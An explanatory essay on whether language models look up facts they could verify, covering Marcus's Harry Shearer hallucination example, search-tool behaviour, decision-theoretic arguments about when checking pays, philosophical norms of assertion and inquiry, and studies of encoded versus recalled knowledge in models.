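# Whether language models check facts they could look up, and how well they recall what they have learned

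## What is the claim that a rational system would look it up?

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it, and a great many people now get answers to factual questions from chatbots and search engines that run on them. Some of these answers are false but read as smoothly as the true ones. People usually call these errors hallucinations. Critics are especially scornful when anyone with a web browser could have checked the fact in seconds. They argue that a rational system would look it up before asserting it.

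In May 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, illustrated this complaint with an AI-written biography of Harry Shearer, which Shearer had forwarded to him. Shearer voices Mr. Burns and Ned Flanders in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in the mock documentary *This Is Spinal Tap*. The biography described him as British, though he is an American from Los Angeles. It also gave the bassist's name as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, wrongly connected Shearer with *Jaws*, and omitted that he co-wrote *Spinal Tap*. The word "American" appears in the first sentence of Shearer's Wikipedia article, and Marcus estimated that a "two second search" for that article would have turned up nearly all the other correct information.

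The essay contains two complaints, and they are easy to confuse. One concerns checking: an easy source existed, and the system made its assertions without consulting it. The other concerns memory. Language models "have surely digested Wikipedia", Marcus writes, and still "can't reliably stick to what is there". A person who had never heard of Shearer, and who wrote the biography without opening a reference book, would deserve the complaint about checking but hardly the one about memory. For someone who had read the article last year and was now sitting in an exam hall, it would be the other way round. (Marcus goes on to infer that the models lack any grasp of reality, which is a much larger claim than either complaint.)

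The complaint about checking also takes for granted that the system could have checked. Whether it could depends on how the particular product works.

### Answering from the weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The program takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. To set the weights, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

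Training on the Wikipedia article about Shearer adjusts a model's weights so that "American" becomes slightly more probable in sentences about Shearer's nationality. The model keeps many small adjustments like this one, but no copy of the article that it could consult. Millions of other pages adjust the same weights, including many about British comic actors. A model can sometimes recite a passage that appeared often in its training data, but it generates the recitation token by token from the weights, as it does all its text.

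Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained model gives "American" a probability of 80 percent as the next word and "British" 15 percent. If it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "British" about one time in seven, in the same confident prose as the rest of the time. Marcus gives a similar explanation. He compares the output to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made sentence, and suspects that "British" got in because it often appears near words for entertainers.

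A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights (also called parameters) without an outside source. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits Petroni and colleagues (2019) with the finding that models store substantial factual knowledge this way. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymized text, asking both for facts without supplying any document. On LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, a model of about three billion weights scored 40.3 percent after ordinary training and 3.8 percent after training on the anonymized text. The difference shows that the knowledge comes from the training text, though these models are small and their scores are little guide to how much a leading system knows.

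Closed-book answering means answering without a search tool or a supplied document, and researchers measure it by switching the tools off. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 closed-book and gained 49.4 points when it could search. A correct closed-book answer cannot have come from search, but the model may have guessed it or worked it out rather than memorized it.

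So a model trained on Wikipedia is roughly in the position of someone who once read it, rather than someone who has it open on the desk. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that a "substantial gap" remains between closed-book answers and answers given with the right passage in the prompt. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that models hold more facts than their plain answers show, so missing knowledge may not account for the whole gap.

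A model's training data also ends at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Claude Fable 5 was trained on data up to January 2026. A model's knowledge can become less reliable even before its training data ends. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. For anything after the cutoff, a model must use an outside source, guess or abstain. The cutoff does not affect Shearer's nationality, because he has been a public figure since the 1950s and any model trained on the web had the fact in its training data from long before its cutoff.

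### What a search tool does

A search tool is a function that a model can call to get web pages while it answers. To make a tool call, the model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format, naming the tool and the words to search for. The software around the model recognizes the format, runs the search and places the results in the model's context, the text from which it predicts the next token. The model then continues writing.

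Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, gives an example with a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date" and answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, citing his Wikipedia article from the results. The search adds the sentence with the date to the model's context. Before the search, the model had at most a trace of that sentence in its weights, which the search does not change.

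Looking something up this way is cheap. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the usual price for processing the text that comes back, and says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches. The company nonetheless does not intend the model to search every time. The guide says that Claude searches for recent events, current prices and details about people or organizations that may have changed, and that it answers "established facts" directly. An actor's nationality would seem to fall among the established facts, which is to say that the intended behavior for a question like the one about Shearer is to answer from the weights. (So, one would think, would the birth date of a mathematician who died in 2001, and there the guide's own example has the model search.)

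### Three situations

The claim that a model "could look it up" may describe any of three situations, and Marcus's complaints apply more to some of them than to others.

A developer can run a model without tools, in which case it can't look anything up. Here the complaint about not checking facts doesn't apply to the model, though it may well apply to the company that chose to sell the product in that form. The complaint about poor memory still applies in full. It is also fair to ask the model to say "I don't know" when its recall is poor.

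In other products the tool is available but optional. OpenAI tells developers that with its web search tool switched on, the model "can choose to search the web or not". The complaint about checking fits this situation best, because the model can look up the source for a cent, and doing so might prevent a wrong answer from the weights. If the model answers from its weights, the complaint about memory also applies.

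In the remaining situation, the source is already in the prompt. A user may have pasted in an article, or the developer may have made searching compulsory, as OpenAI does with gpt-5-search-api, a separate model that always searches before it responds. If the answer is still wrong although the right text is there, the model has failed to follow that text, not failed to search or remember. Marcus cites a test of this kind, in which each model was given the relevant CNN articles and asked 60 questions. Between 15 and 60 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the model, and he calls the best of those results "pathetic" for an open-book exam. The test is evidence of how well models read a source they are given, but not of whether they look for one.

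Marcus attributes the Shearer biography to Google AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. That product did not work closed-book, so the biography does not fit the first situation, a model with no tool and a bad memory, though Marcus's Mad Libs explanation suggests that it does. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), published two months before the essay, describes a customized model that works with the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Google designed the summaries to show only information that good web results support, and claimed that they "generally" do not hallucinate as other products might.

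If the attribution is right, the system had a search engine and still produced "British". The search may have returned a poor page, or the model may have departed from a good one; Google concedes that AI Overviews may misinterpret web content. Marcus does not show which pages the system retrieved, so it is unclear which happened. The example is weak evidence that models fail to look things up, and somewhat better evidence that connecting a model to a search engine does not guarantee a correct answer.

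### What has changed since the essay

The essay's claim that language models "don't, for example, ever fact check" has aged worse than the rest of it. The claim still holds for a model with no tools, but it was too strong for the products people use even in May 2025. Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* reports that ChatGPT was already searching on 46 percent of queries in late 2024. Semrush, the marketing-software company that owns the site that published the article, got this figure by analyzing browsing records from a large American panel. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may now search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, even for people who use it for free or without signing in.

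It is harder to tell how often products search, and the available figures disagree even on whether the rate is rising or falling. Semrush's figure for ChatGPT had fallen to 34.5 percent by February 2026, when its latest data end. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of responses involving a search rose for all four. Only about 6 percent of all ChatGPT exchanges in those logs involved a search, but the logs go back to a time when ChatGPT seldom or never searched. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of question. The marketing firm Graphite, in *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*, found that ChatGPT searched for 58 percent of its responses in August 2026 to prompts that asked it to compare things such as products or companies.

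Some of this disagreement must come from differences in users and questions. Amani and colleagues removed that source of variation by giving four models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally triggered a search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. These rates vary too widely to support a general claim that language models check, or that they never do.

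Part of Marcus's criticism still holds, because he asked for a system that compares its finished work with a reference, and most of this searching happens before the answer is written. A model that searches first and then writes has not necessarily checked each sentence of its draft against the page it found.

### From question to answer

A search-equipped model can get Shearer's nationality right in more than one way, and it can go wrong at several points. Amani and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model recognizes that its parametric knowledge is insufficient, queries a search tool, and combines the results with what it already knows. Adding recall as the first step, and separating recognition from the decision to search that should follow it, gives a chain of four abilities.

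The first step is recall, which means producing a stored fact when a question calls for it. A model that reliably produces the correct answer, "American", doesn't need Wikipedia. The second is self-knowledge, the ability to tell which questions it will answer correctly. If the model produces the wrong answer, "British", with no internal sign of trouble, nothing prompts a search. The third is deciding to search, because a sign of doubt doesn't help if the model answers anyway. The last is using the evidence. With the article in its context, the model has to give the article's answer, even where its weights favor a different one.

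Strength in one part of the process can make up for weakness in another. Poor recall does little harm if the model detects it and has a tool to look up the answer. If a developer makes every question trigger a search, the model doesn't need to recognize what it doesn't know, though the extra searches cost money and take time. But reading sources faithfully doesn't help on questions where the model never opens one.

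## When is it rational to check a fact?

People assert most of what they know without checking it first. It is reasonable to tell a visitor that the station is on the left without consulting a map. A surgeon who is already sure which kidney to remove is also being reasonable when she looks at the chart again. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can explain both cases through the value of information, which is how much an agent (anyone or anything that makes a choice) can expect a decision to improve by gathering evidence first.

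### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The bettor can work out the chance that a horse named Eclipse will win from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything known about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, which seems to leave no reason to prefer the better-informed one. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a short note in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's argument and its forerunners.

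Good assumed an agent that follows Bayesian decision theory. It assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and it assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome would be. It picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. When it learns something, it conditionalizes, which means that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned. Good proved that if such an agent can make a free observation before choosing, its expected utility is never lower if it looks first than if it chooses at once. It is higher if some result the agent thinks possible would change its choice.

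Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives an example in which two horses seem equally likely to win, and a bet on either one wins $1 or loses $2. Without more information, it is sensible not to bet. But horse A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, horse B has the same chance in sunshine, and an accurate weather report is free. Anyone who checks the report can bet on the favored horse and gain 25 cents on average, whatever the forecast.

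In general, let *a* stand for the available acts, *e* for the possible results of the observation, and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of an act once the agent has learned a result. The two plans are worth:

Choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*)

Looking first: Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*)

An agent that looks before acting can choose the best act for each possible result, while one that acts now must choose a single act for all of them. The agent that looks can still take that same act whatever the result, so on average it does at least as well. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation, where a government that can choose the best tax regime for each American state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on them all.

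The guarantee concerns expectations, calculated in advance from the agent's own probabilities, so a bet made after checking can still lose. Good's reasoning also covers evidence that the agent already has. Ayer had asked about using all the evidence one already has, and Good replied that this evidence is like a record, and that consulting it is itself an observation. By that argument, trying to remember is worthwhile on the same terms as searching, "provided that the cost is negligible".

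### When looking costs something or may mislead

As Ahmed and Salow point out, an observation is free only if it takes no money or time and doesn't prevent you from doing something else, and hardly any real check meets that standard. For any other check, the theorem guarantees only that the benefit is not negative before the money, time and lost opportunities are subtracted. Whether the benefit outweighs them depends on the case.

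Good also assumed that looking doesn't affect the thing at stake. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, mentions a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by first learning who the villain is. Both also discuss stranger cases, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and the theorem fails under some versions of decision theory. These exceptions don't matter much for ordinary facts, since reading Harry Shearer's Wikipedia article, for example, has no effect on where he comes from.

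The risk of misreading the evidence matters more. Skyrms notes that the proof requires an agent to be certain that it will conditionalize on what it sees and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a brain parasite to make them believe the opposite of every observation would do better not to look. Neth gives a less fanciful example. Someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann may bet on the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2. She can see the first toss for free. A perfect reasoner would ignore it, since the tosses are independent. But Ann thinks there is a small chance, ε, that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 percent confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then accept a bet with an expected loss of 50 cents. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her and not looking is worth 0, so she should not look. This holds even if Ann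 would in fact have reasoned perfectly, because her decision depends on the chance she assigns to making a mistake.

Wheeler describes Bayesian "lore" that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of learning. Ann's case seems to fit that lore poorly, because the observation takes nothing from her and changes none of her payoffs.

 Neth counts the information as free in exactly Good's sense: only Ann's beliefs change.

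Checking may do harm even when the reasoning is sound. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance can locate the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, and two of those are even, so the evidence favors "even" when the truth is odd. The evidence favors the wrong answer at every other position too, so someone planning to bet on odd or even should not look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example relies on a disputed account of inexact perception. An older finding they cite from Geanakoplos (1989) is more relevant to web searches. It is that the theorem can fail for agents that take signals at face value. An agent that treats a page calling Shearer British as proof, rather than as evidence that somebody wrote that, may end up worse informed than before it searched.

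### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −*k*, and "I don't know" 0. An agent answering from memory has a 0.90 chance of being right. A search carries a penalty of 0.2 and raises the chance to 0.95, after allowing for bad pages and misreading. An answer with chance *p* of being right has an expected value of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), minus the penalty for any search.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right from memory and a 95% chance after searching. A right answer earns 1 point, and searching deducts 0.2. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering from memory is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 points on average and searching is worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the agent should answer without checking. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, memory is worth 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 and searching is worth 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent should check, even though it is just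 as confident in its memory as before.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer from memory | Search, then answer | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | Answer from memory |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Memory and search tie |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Search |
| 20 | −1.1 | −0.25 | 0 | Abstain |

The search gain is the chance of a right answer with a search minus the chance without one. Searching is better than answering from memory when this gain, multiplied by (1 + *k*), exceeds the penalty for searching. The factor is 1 + *k* because replacing a wrong answer with a right one earns the reward of 1 and avoids the penalty of *k*.

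Confidence affects this formula only through the gain. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being right about something that no web page records. A search would lose 0.2 and teach it nothing, so it should guess or abstain, depending on the stakes. Even a search that would help isn't worthwhile if it improves the expected score by less than the 0.2 lost in searching. But an agent with a 0.97 chance of being right should still search if the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 and the source is sure to settle the matter, because its expected score is 0.8 with the search and 0.7 without it.

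If the only cost is Anthropic's price of one cent a search, a gain of 0.05 makes a search worthwhile when a right answer is worth over 20 cents more than a wrong one. One page may also settle several facts, as Shearer's Wikipedia article would have done for his biography. In the example with *k* = 1, a search isn't worthwhile until the page covers three facts.

The value of 0.3 for searching at *k* = 9 assumes that the agent always answers afterwards. It can do better by comparing the page with its memory and abstaining when they disagree. Suppose there are only two possible answers, "American" and "British", and that the page is right 95 percent of the time whether or not memory is. The page and memory then agree 86 percent of the time, and when they do, their answer is right more than 99 percent of the time. When they disagree, the page is right only about 68 percent of the time, which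 is too low to justify answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. Abstaining in those cases raises the value of searching from 0.3 to 0.61.

All these calculations use the true chances, which the agent may not know. Suppose the agent believes its memory has a 0.90 chance of being right, but the true chance is only 0.60, and a wrong answer is again worth −1. Answering from memory is then worth 0.2 and searching 0.7. But the agent still calculates 0.8 for memory, so it does not search. Although it applies the rule correctly, it loses an average of 0.5 on each such question.

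A more overconfident agent may see no point in searching even when a search takes no time or effort. If it is 99 percent sure of "American" and reads "British" on a page that it considers 95 percent reliable, it would still be about 84 percent sure of "American". It would give the same answer whatever the page said, so it expects no benefit from reading it. Good's theorem gives an agent a positive reason to look only if the agent believes the evidence might change its answer, so the theorem doesn't help an agent that wrongly believes no available evidence would.

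### Asserting, and checking what one already knows

The example treats an answer as a bet, but many philosophers think assertion has its own standard. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson proposed that one should assert something only if one knows it. Some support for this comes from lotteries. Before the result is announced, it seems wrong to tell the holder of one ticket in a million flatly that the ticket has lost. The statement is almost certainly true, but the holder could fairly ask how you know.

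Jennifer Lackey defended a weaker standard in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), on which speakers should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. Her best-known example is a creationist schoolteacher who tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe it herself, so on the usual view she doesn't know it, yet she seems to do nothing wrong in asserting it.

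In the worked example, someone who is 90 percent sure that Shearer is American, and has little at stake, should answer from memory. On Williamson's view, being 90 percent sure probably doesn't entitle them to say "He's American", though it does entitle them to say "I think he's American". Lackey's standard may permit the flat statement, depending on where the confidence comes from. Neither standard directly requires checking, because a speaker can always hedge or say nothing. But both give the speaker a reason to check when a hedge isn't acceptable, as in a reference work or a published biography.

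Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, argues that people who already know something can have reason to check it, but only up to a point. Her example is a person who turns off the stove, looks at the dial, feels the burner, telephones a neighbor, and keeps checking. Friedman holds that to inquire into a question is to suspend judgment on it. One double-check can be good practice, as part of looking after one's beliefs. But the evidence eventually becomes too strong to justify suspending judgment, and any further checking is then a fault in the person's thinking as well as a waste of time, even if each check would strengthen the evidence. This doesn't contradict Good, because Friedman objects to reopening the question and not to receiving more evidence, such as an unprompted call from the building superintendent saying that the stove is off.

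In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard rejects the link between inquiry and suspended judgment. In one example, a student named Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets *x* = 15, and then substitutes 15 into the original equation. Woodard argues that Riley knows the answer throughout and checks to become more confident. Other people double-check what they know to guard against a different source of error, or to make a belief harder to dislodge later. If checking destroyed knowledge, a diligent student with time to go over the exam would know less while checking than a classmate who had run out of time. In *Inquiry*, Weatherson (2024) also accepts that double-checking can be reasonable, because inquirers may have good reason to set aside something they know.

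I find no practical conflict here large enough to matter for a single lookup.

Friedman and Woodard disagree about what happens to knowledge during a check, but both allow that a person who knows something may reasonably check it once. Friedman adds that repeating the same test soon becomes pointless. Riley's substitution is a different test from solving the equation again. Similarly, opening an article is a different test from asking a model the same question twice, since both of the model's answers come from the same weights.

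It is harder to settle whether someone who knows a fact is ever required to check it. The example of the surgeon with the chart comes from Jessica Brown. She holds that the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased but must still check because of the stakes. Woodard is sympathetic to this claim but doesn't commit to it, noting that the "must" may be a requirement of the profession rather than of rational belief.

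### Whether there is a duty to look

Philosophers also disagree about people who don't know a fact and don't look it up. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, held that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Nobody has evidence on whether the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. But because this standard concerns only the evidence someone already has, a person with modest evidence that Shearer is British may still hold a justified belief, even if they could have opened the encyclopedia and didn't.

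Feldman later maintained that when to gather more evidence is a moral or prudential question. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, describe this as the orthodox position, and report Brian Hedden's remark that rationality doesn't oblige anyone to spend a lifetime reading Wikipedia. They reply that a duty can be real and still give way to more pressing ones. People also criticize one another as thinkers, and not only as moral agents, for laziness, gullibility and staying inside a bubble of agreeable sources. And the line between evidence one has and evidence one could easily get is vague. (A fact that takes effort to remember seems to lie somewhere near it.)

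Some positions fall in between. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that evidentialists who accept a duty to believe well must also accept some duties to inquire. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps the evidentialist account of justification but adds a separate duty to acquire evidence, so someone can hold a justified belief and still be irresponsible. Sanford Goldberg argues that the evidence people should have had depends on what others may legitimately expect of them. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* objects that this lets bad social expectations determine what evidence people should have had.

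Most of this disagreement is about how to classify the failure. On any of these views, a biographer who never looks up the subject's nationality has let readers down. Even a strict evidentialist can call the omission imprudent or wrong, while denying that it alone makes the belief irrational. Critics who call a system irrational for not checking therefore need either a duty like the one Flores and Woodard defend or a practical argument like the worked example, with the downsides and probabilities specified.

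### "Always check" as a policy

Estimating the value of a search takes effort too. An agent that calculated the value of every possible search, then the value of doing that calculation, and so on, would never answer anything. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that real agents, with limited time, information and computing power, satisfice, which means they take the first option that meets a standard they have set rather than looking for the best one. Someone satisficing about facts might stop at the first reputable page that gives a clear answer.

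Satisficing leaves open where to set the standard. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), proposed setting it by finding the strategy that makes the best use of an agent's limited computational resources, considering both the quality of its decisions and the computation needed to reach them. Strategies are assessed over the range of problems the agent actually meets, so a good one may still give the wrong result in a particular case.

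Always checking can be a good policy for an agent that can't tell when its memory is reliable. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. The agent's memory is right 90 percent of the time on some questions (the strong ones) and 60 percent of the time on the others (the weak ones), but the agent feels 90 percent sure about all of them. Always searching averages 0.7 points per question after subtracting a penalty for each search. Never searching averages 0.8 on strong questions and 0.2 on weak ones, so always searching is better if more than one question in six is weak. If half are weak, never searching averages 0.5, always searching 0.7, and searching only on the weak questions 0.75. Knowing which questions were weak would therefore add only 0.05 to the average from always searching. If the search penalty were less than 0.1, always searching would be best even for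 an agent with that knowledge.

The slogan is most useful to an agent that is bad at judging how reliable its memory is, can search with little effort, and reads what it finds accurately. It is least useful when no source has the answer or the agent is likely to misread the source, and the agent may then do better to abstain from answering.

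## Do models hold facts that they cannot recall?

A model that answers wrongly from memory may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. A model that calls Harry Shearer British writes the same sentence in either case. But the difference affects how to judge Marcus's complaint that models have digested Wikipedia and still misstate it, because a model that never stored an article's facts did not digest the article in any useful sense. It also affects the remedy, since a developer might add training data or use a larger model to address missing facts, but these changes may not help a model that already holds them.

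Researchers call a fact encoded if the weights store it, and they call an error on an encoded fact a recall failure. They cannot look a fact up directly in the weights, so they infer whether it is encoded. Three recent studies did this by reading a model's internal states, by giving the model the text it probably learned the fact from, and by supplying the first piece of the right answer.

### Scoring answers from the inside

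Because models choose their words partly at random, a single reply is poor evidence of what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore collected many candidate answers to each question and gave every candidate a score. They defined knowledge of the answer as the share of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher:

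K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Random scores would give a K of about one half. If K is 1, every right answer outscores every wrong one, which the paper counts as perfect knowledge.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probability that the model writes the candidate, or that it replies "correct" when shown the candidate. Internal scores come from a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes to produce its next token. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher K than every external score.

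The study covered three open models with seven to nine billion weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its roughly 1,700 questions asked who a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician and who wrote a book, which are all hard to guess. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it had not come up. They trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 separate questions that the model could answer. Training on questions that the model couldn't answer might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knows the answer, rather than which answer is right.

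For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher K than any external score. The gap averaged 40 percent of the best external score and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because the model was fairly good at judging answers it was unlikely to write.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores for six candidates were:

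| Candidate | Right? | Chance of writing it | Chance of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW". In 1,000 tries it sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. The probe still scored both right answers above all four wrong ones. K depends only on the order of the scores, so this counts as perfect knowledge, even though the probe scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group" and gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right.

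On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure is 7.2 percent if we count only questions where the model gave no right answer in any wording and had less than a 1 percent chance of writing the correct one. A probe that had only learned which answers the model tends to write would have ranked these correct answers near the bottom. The 7.2 percent makes up only about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. For most of the others, the simplest explanation is that these small models lack the fact, unless a better probe would find more.

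Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answer to the samples by hand raised it to 32.0 percent, but that requires already knowing the answer.

The study's definition of knowledge covers every way of phrasing a question, but the researchers tested only one phrasing of each. They also used only small models, because they had to generate and grade so many answers.

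### What a probe's success shows

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output probabilities. They asked a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time and scored 50 percent, because half of the conclusions were valid. A probe, however, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time.

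The model's output probabilities did nearly as well as the probe. The model always gave YES a higher probability than NO, but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. When a valid conclusion was compared with an invalid one, the valid one had the larger gap 89 percent of the time. Accepting a YES only when the gap was large raised the model's score from 50 to 81 percent without using the hidden states. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities almost disappeared.

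This explanation doesn't carry over directly to the questions about buses and spouses. K is based on the order of the scores, so a badly placed cutoff between YES and NO could not lower it, yet the probe still beat the output scores. A bigger problem is their finding that, when models wrote their answers freely, a classifier using just ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes or better. Some of a probe's success may therefore come from what an answer looks like. Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because "Volvo Buses" looks more like the name of a manufacturer than "BMW engines" does.

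A probe is trained to extract information from a model's hidden states. Even if it finds the right answer there, the model may not use that information itself.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes trained on the same hidden states. One predicted the right option and was more accurate than the model's own answers. The other predicted which option the model would choose, often with more than 90 percent accuracy. When the two disagreed, the model's answer usually matched the second probe's prediction. A probe's ability to extract the right answer doesn't show that the model can use it. Researchers would also need evidence that the signal affects what the model does.

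### Completing the article but failing the question

A behavioral test avoids this difficulty because it counts only what the model writes. It also works on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of their examples is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model encodes a fact like this, the researchers give it the start of the Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer, and let it complete the sentence. In a second task, they keep the passage but replace the unfinished sentence with a direct question. The model attempts each task eight times, without thinking (text that a model generates for itself before its final answer), and passes if more than half of its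 gradable answers are right. The researchers count the fact as encoded if the model passes either task. They reason that a model can hardly reproduce a fact in the setting where it probably learned it unless its weights store that fact.

To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two direct questions ask where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In each pair, one question is close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational. The model must pass all four, and it attempts them with and without thinking.

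The results sort every fact into one of five knowledge profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models:

| Profile | Completes the passage? | Passes all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
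| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Models rarely infer a fact they have not encoded. A model might, for example, connect Oasis to the Boardwalk by reasoning that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

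Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the leading models when the study appeared. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but could not recall without it, and no more than 20 percent of the facts that they did not encode. The completion test predicts whether thinking will help, so it seems to detect a real difference between facts.

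Larger models had usually encoded more of the facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent. Recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent because the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall.

Facts from little-read articles were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed fifth. But of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed articles and 84.6 percent of those from the most-viewed.

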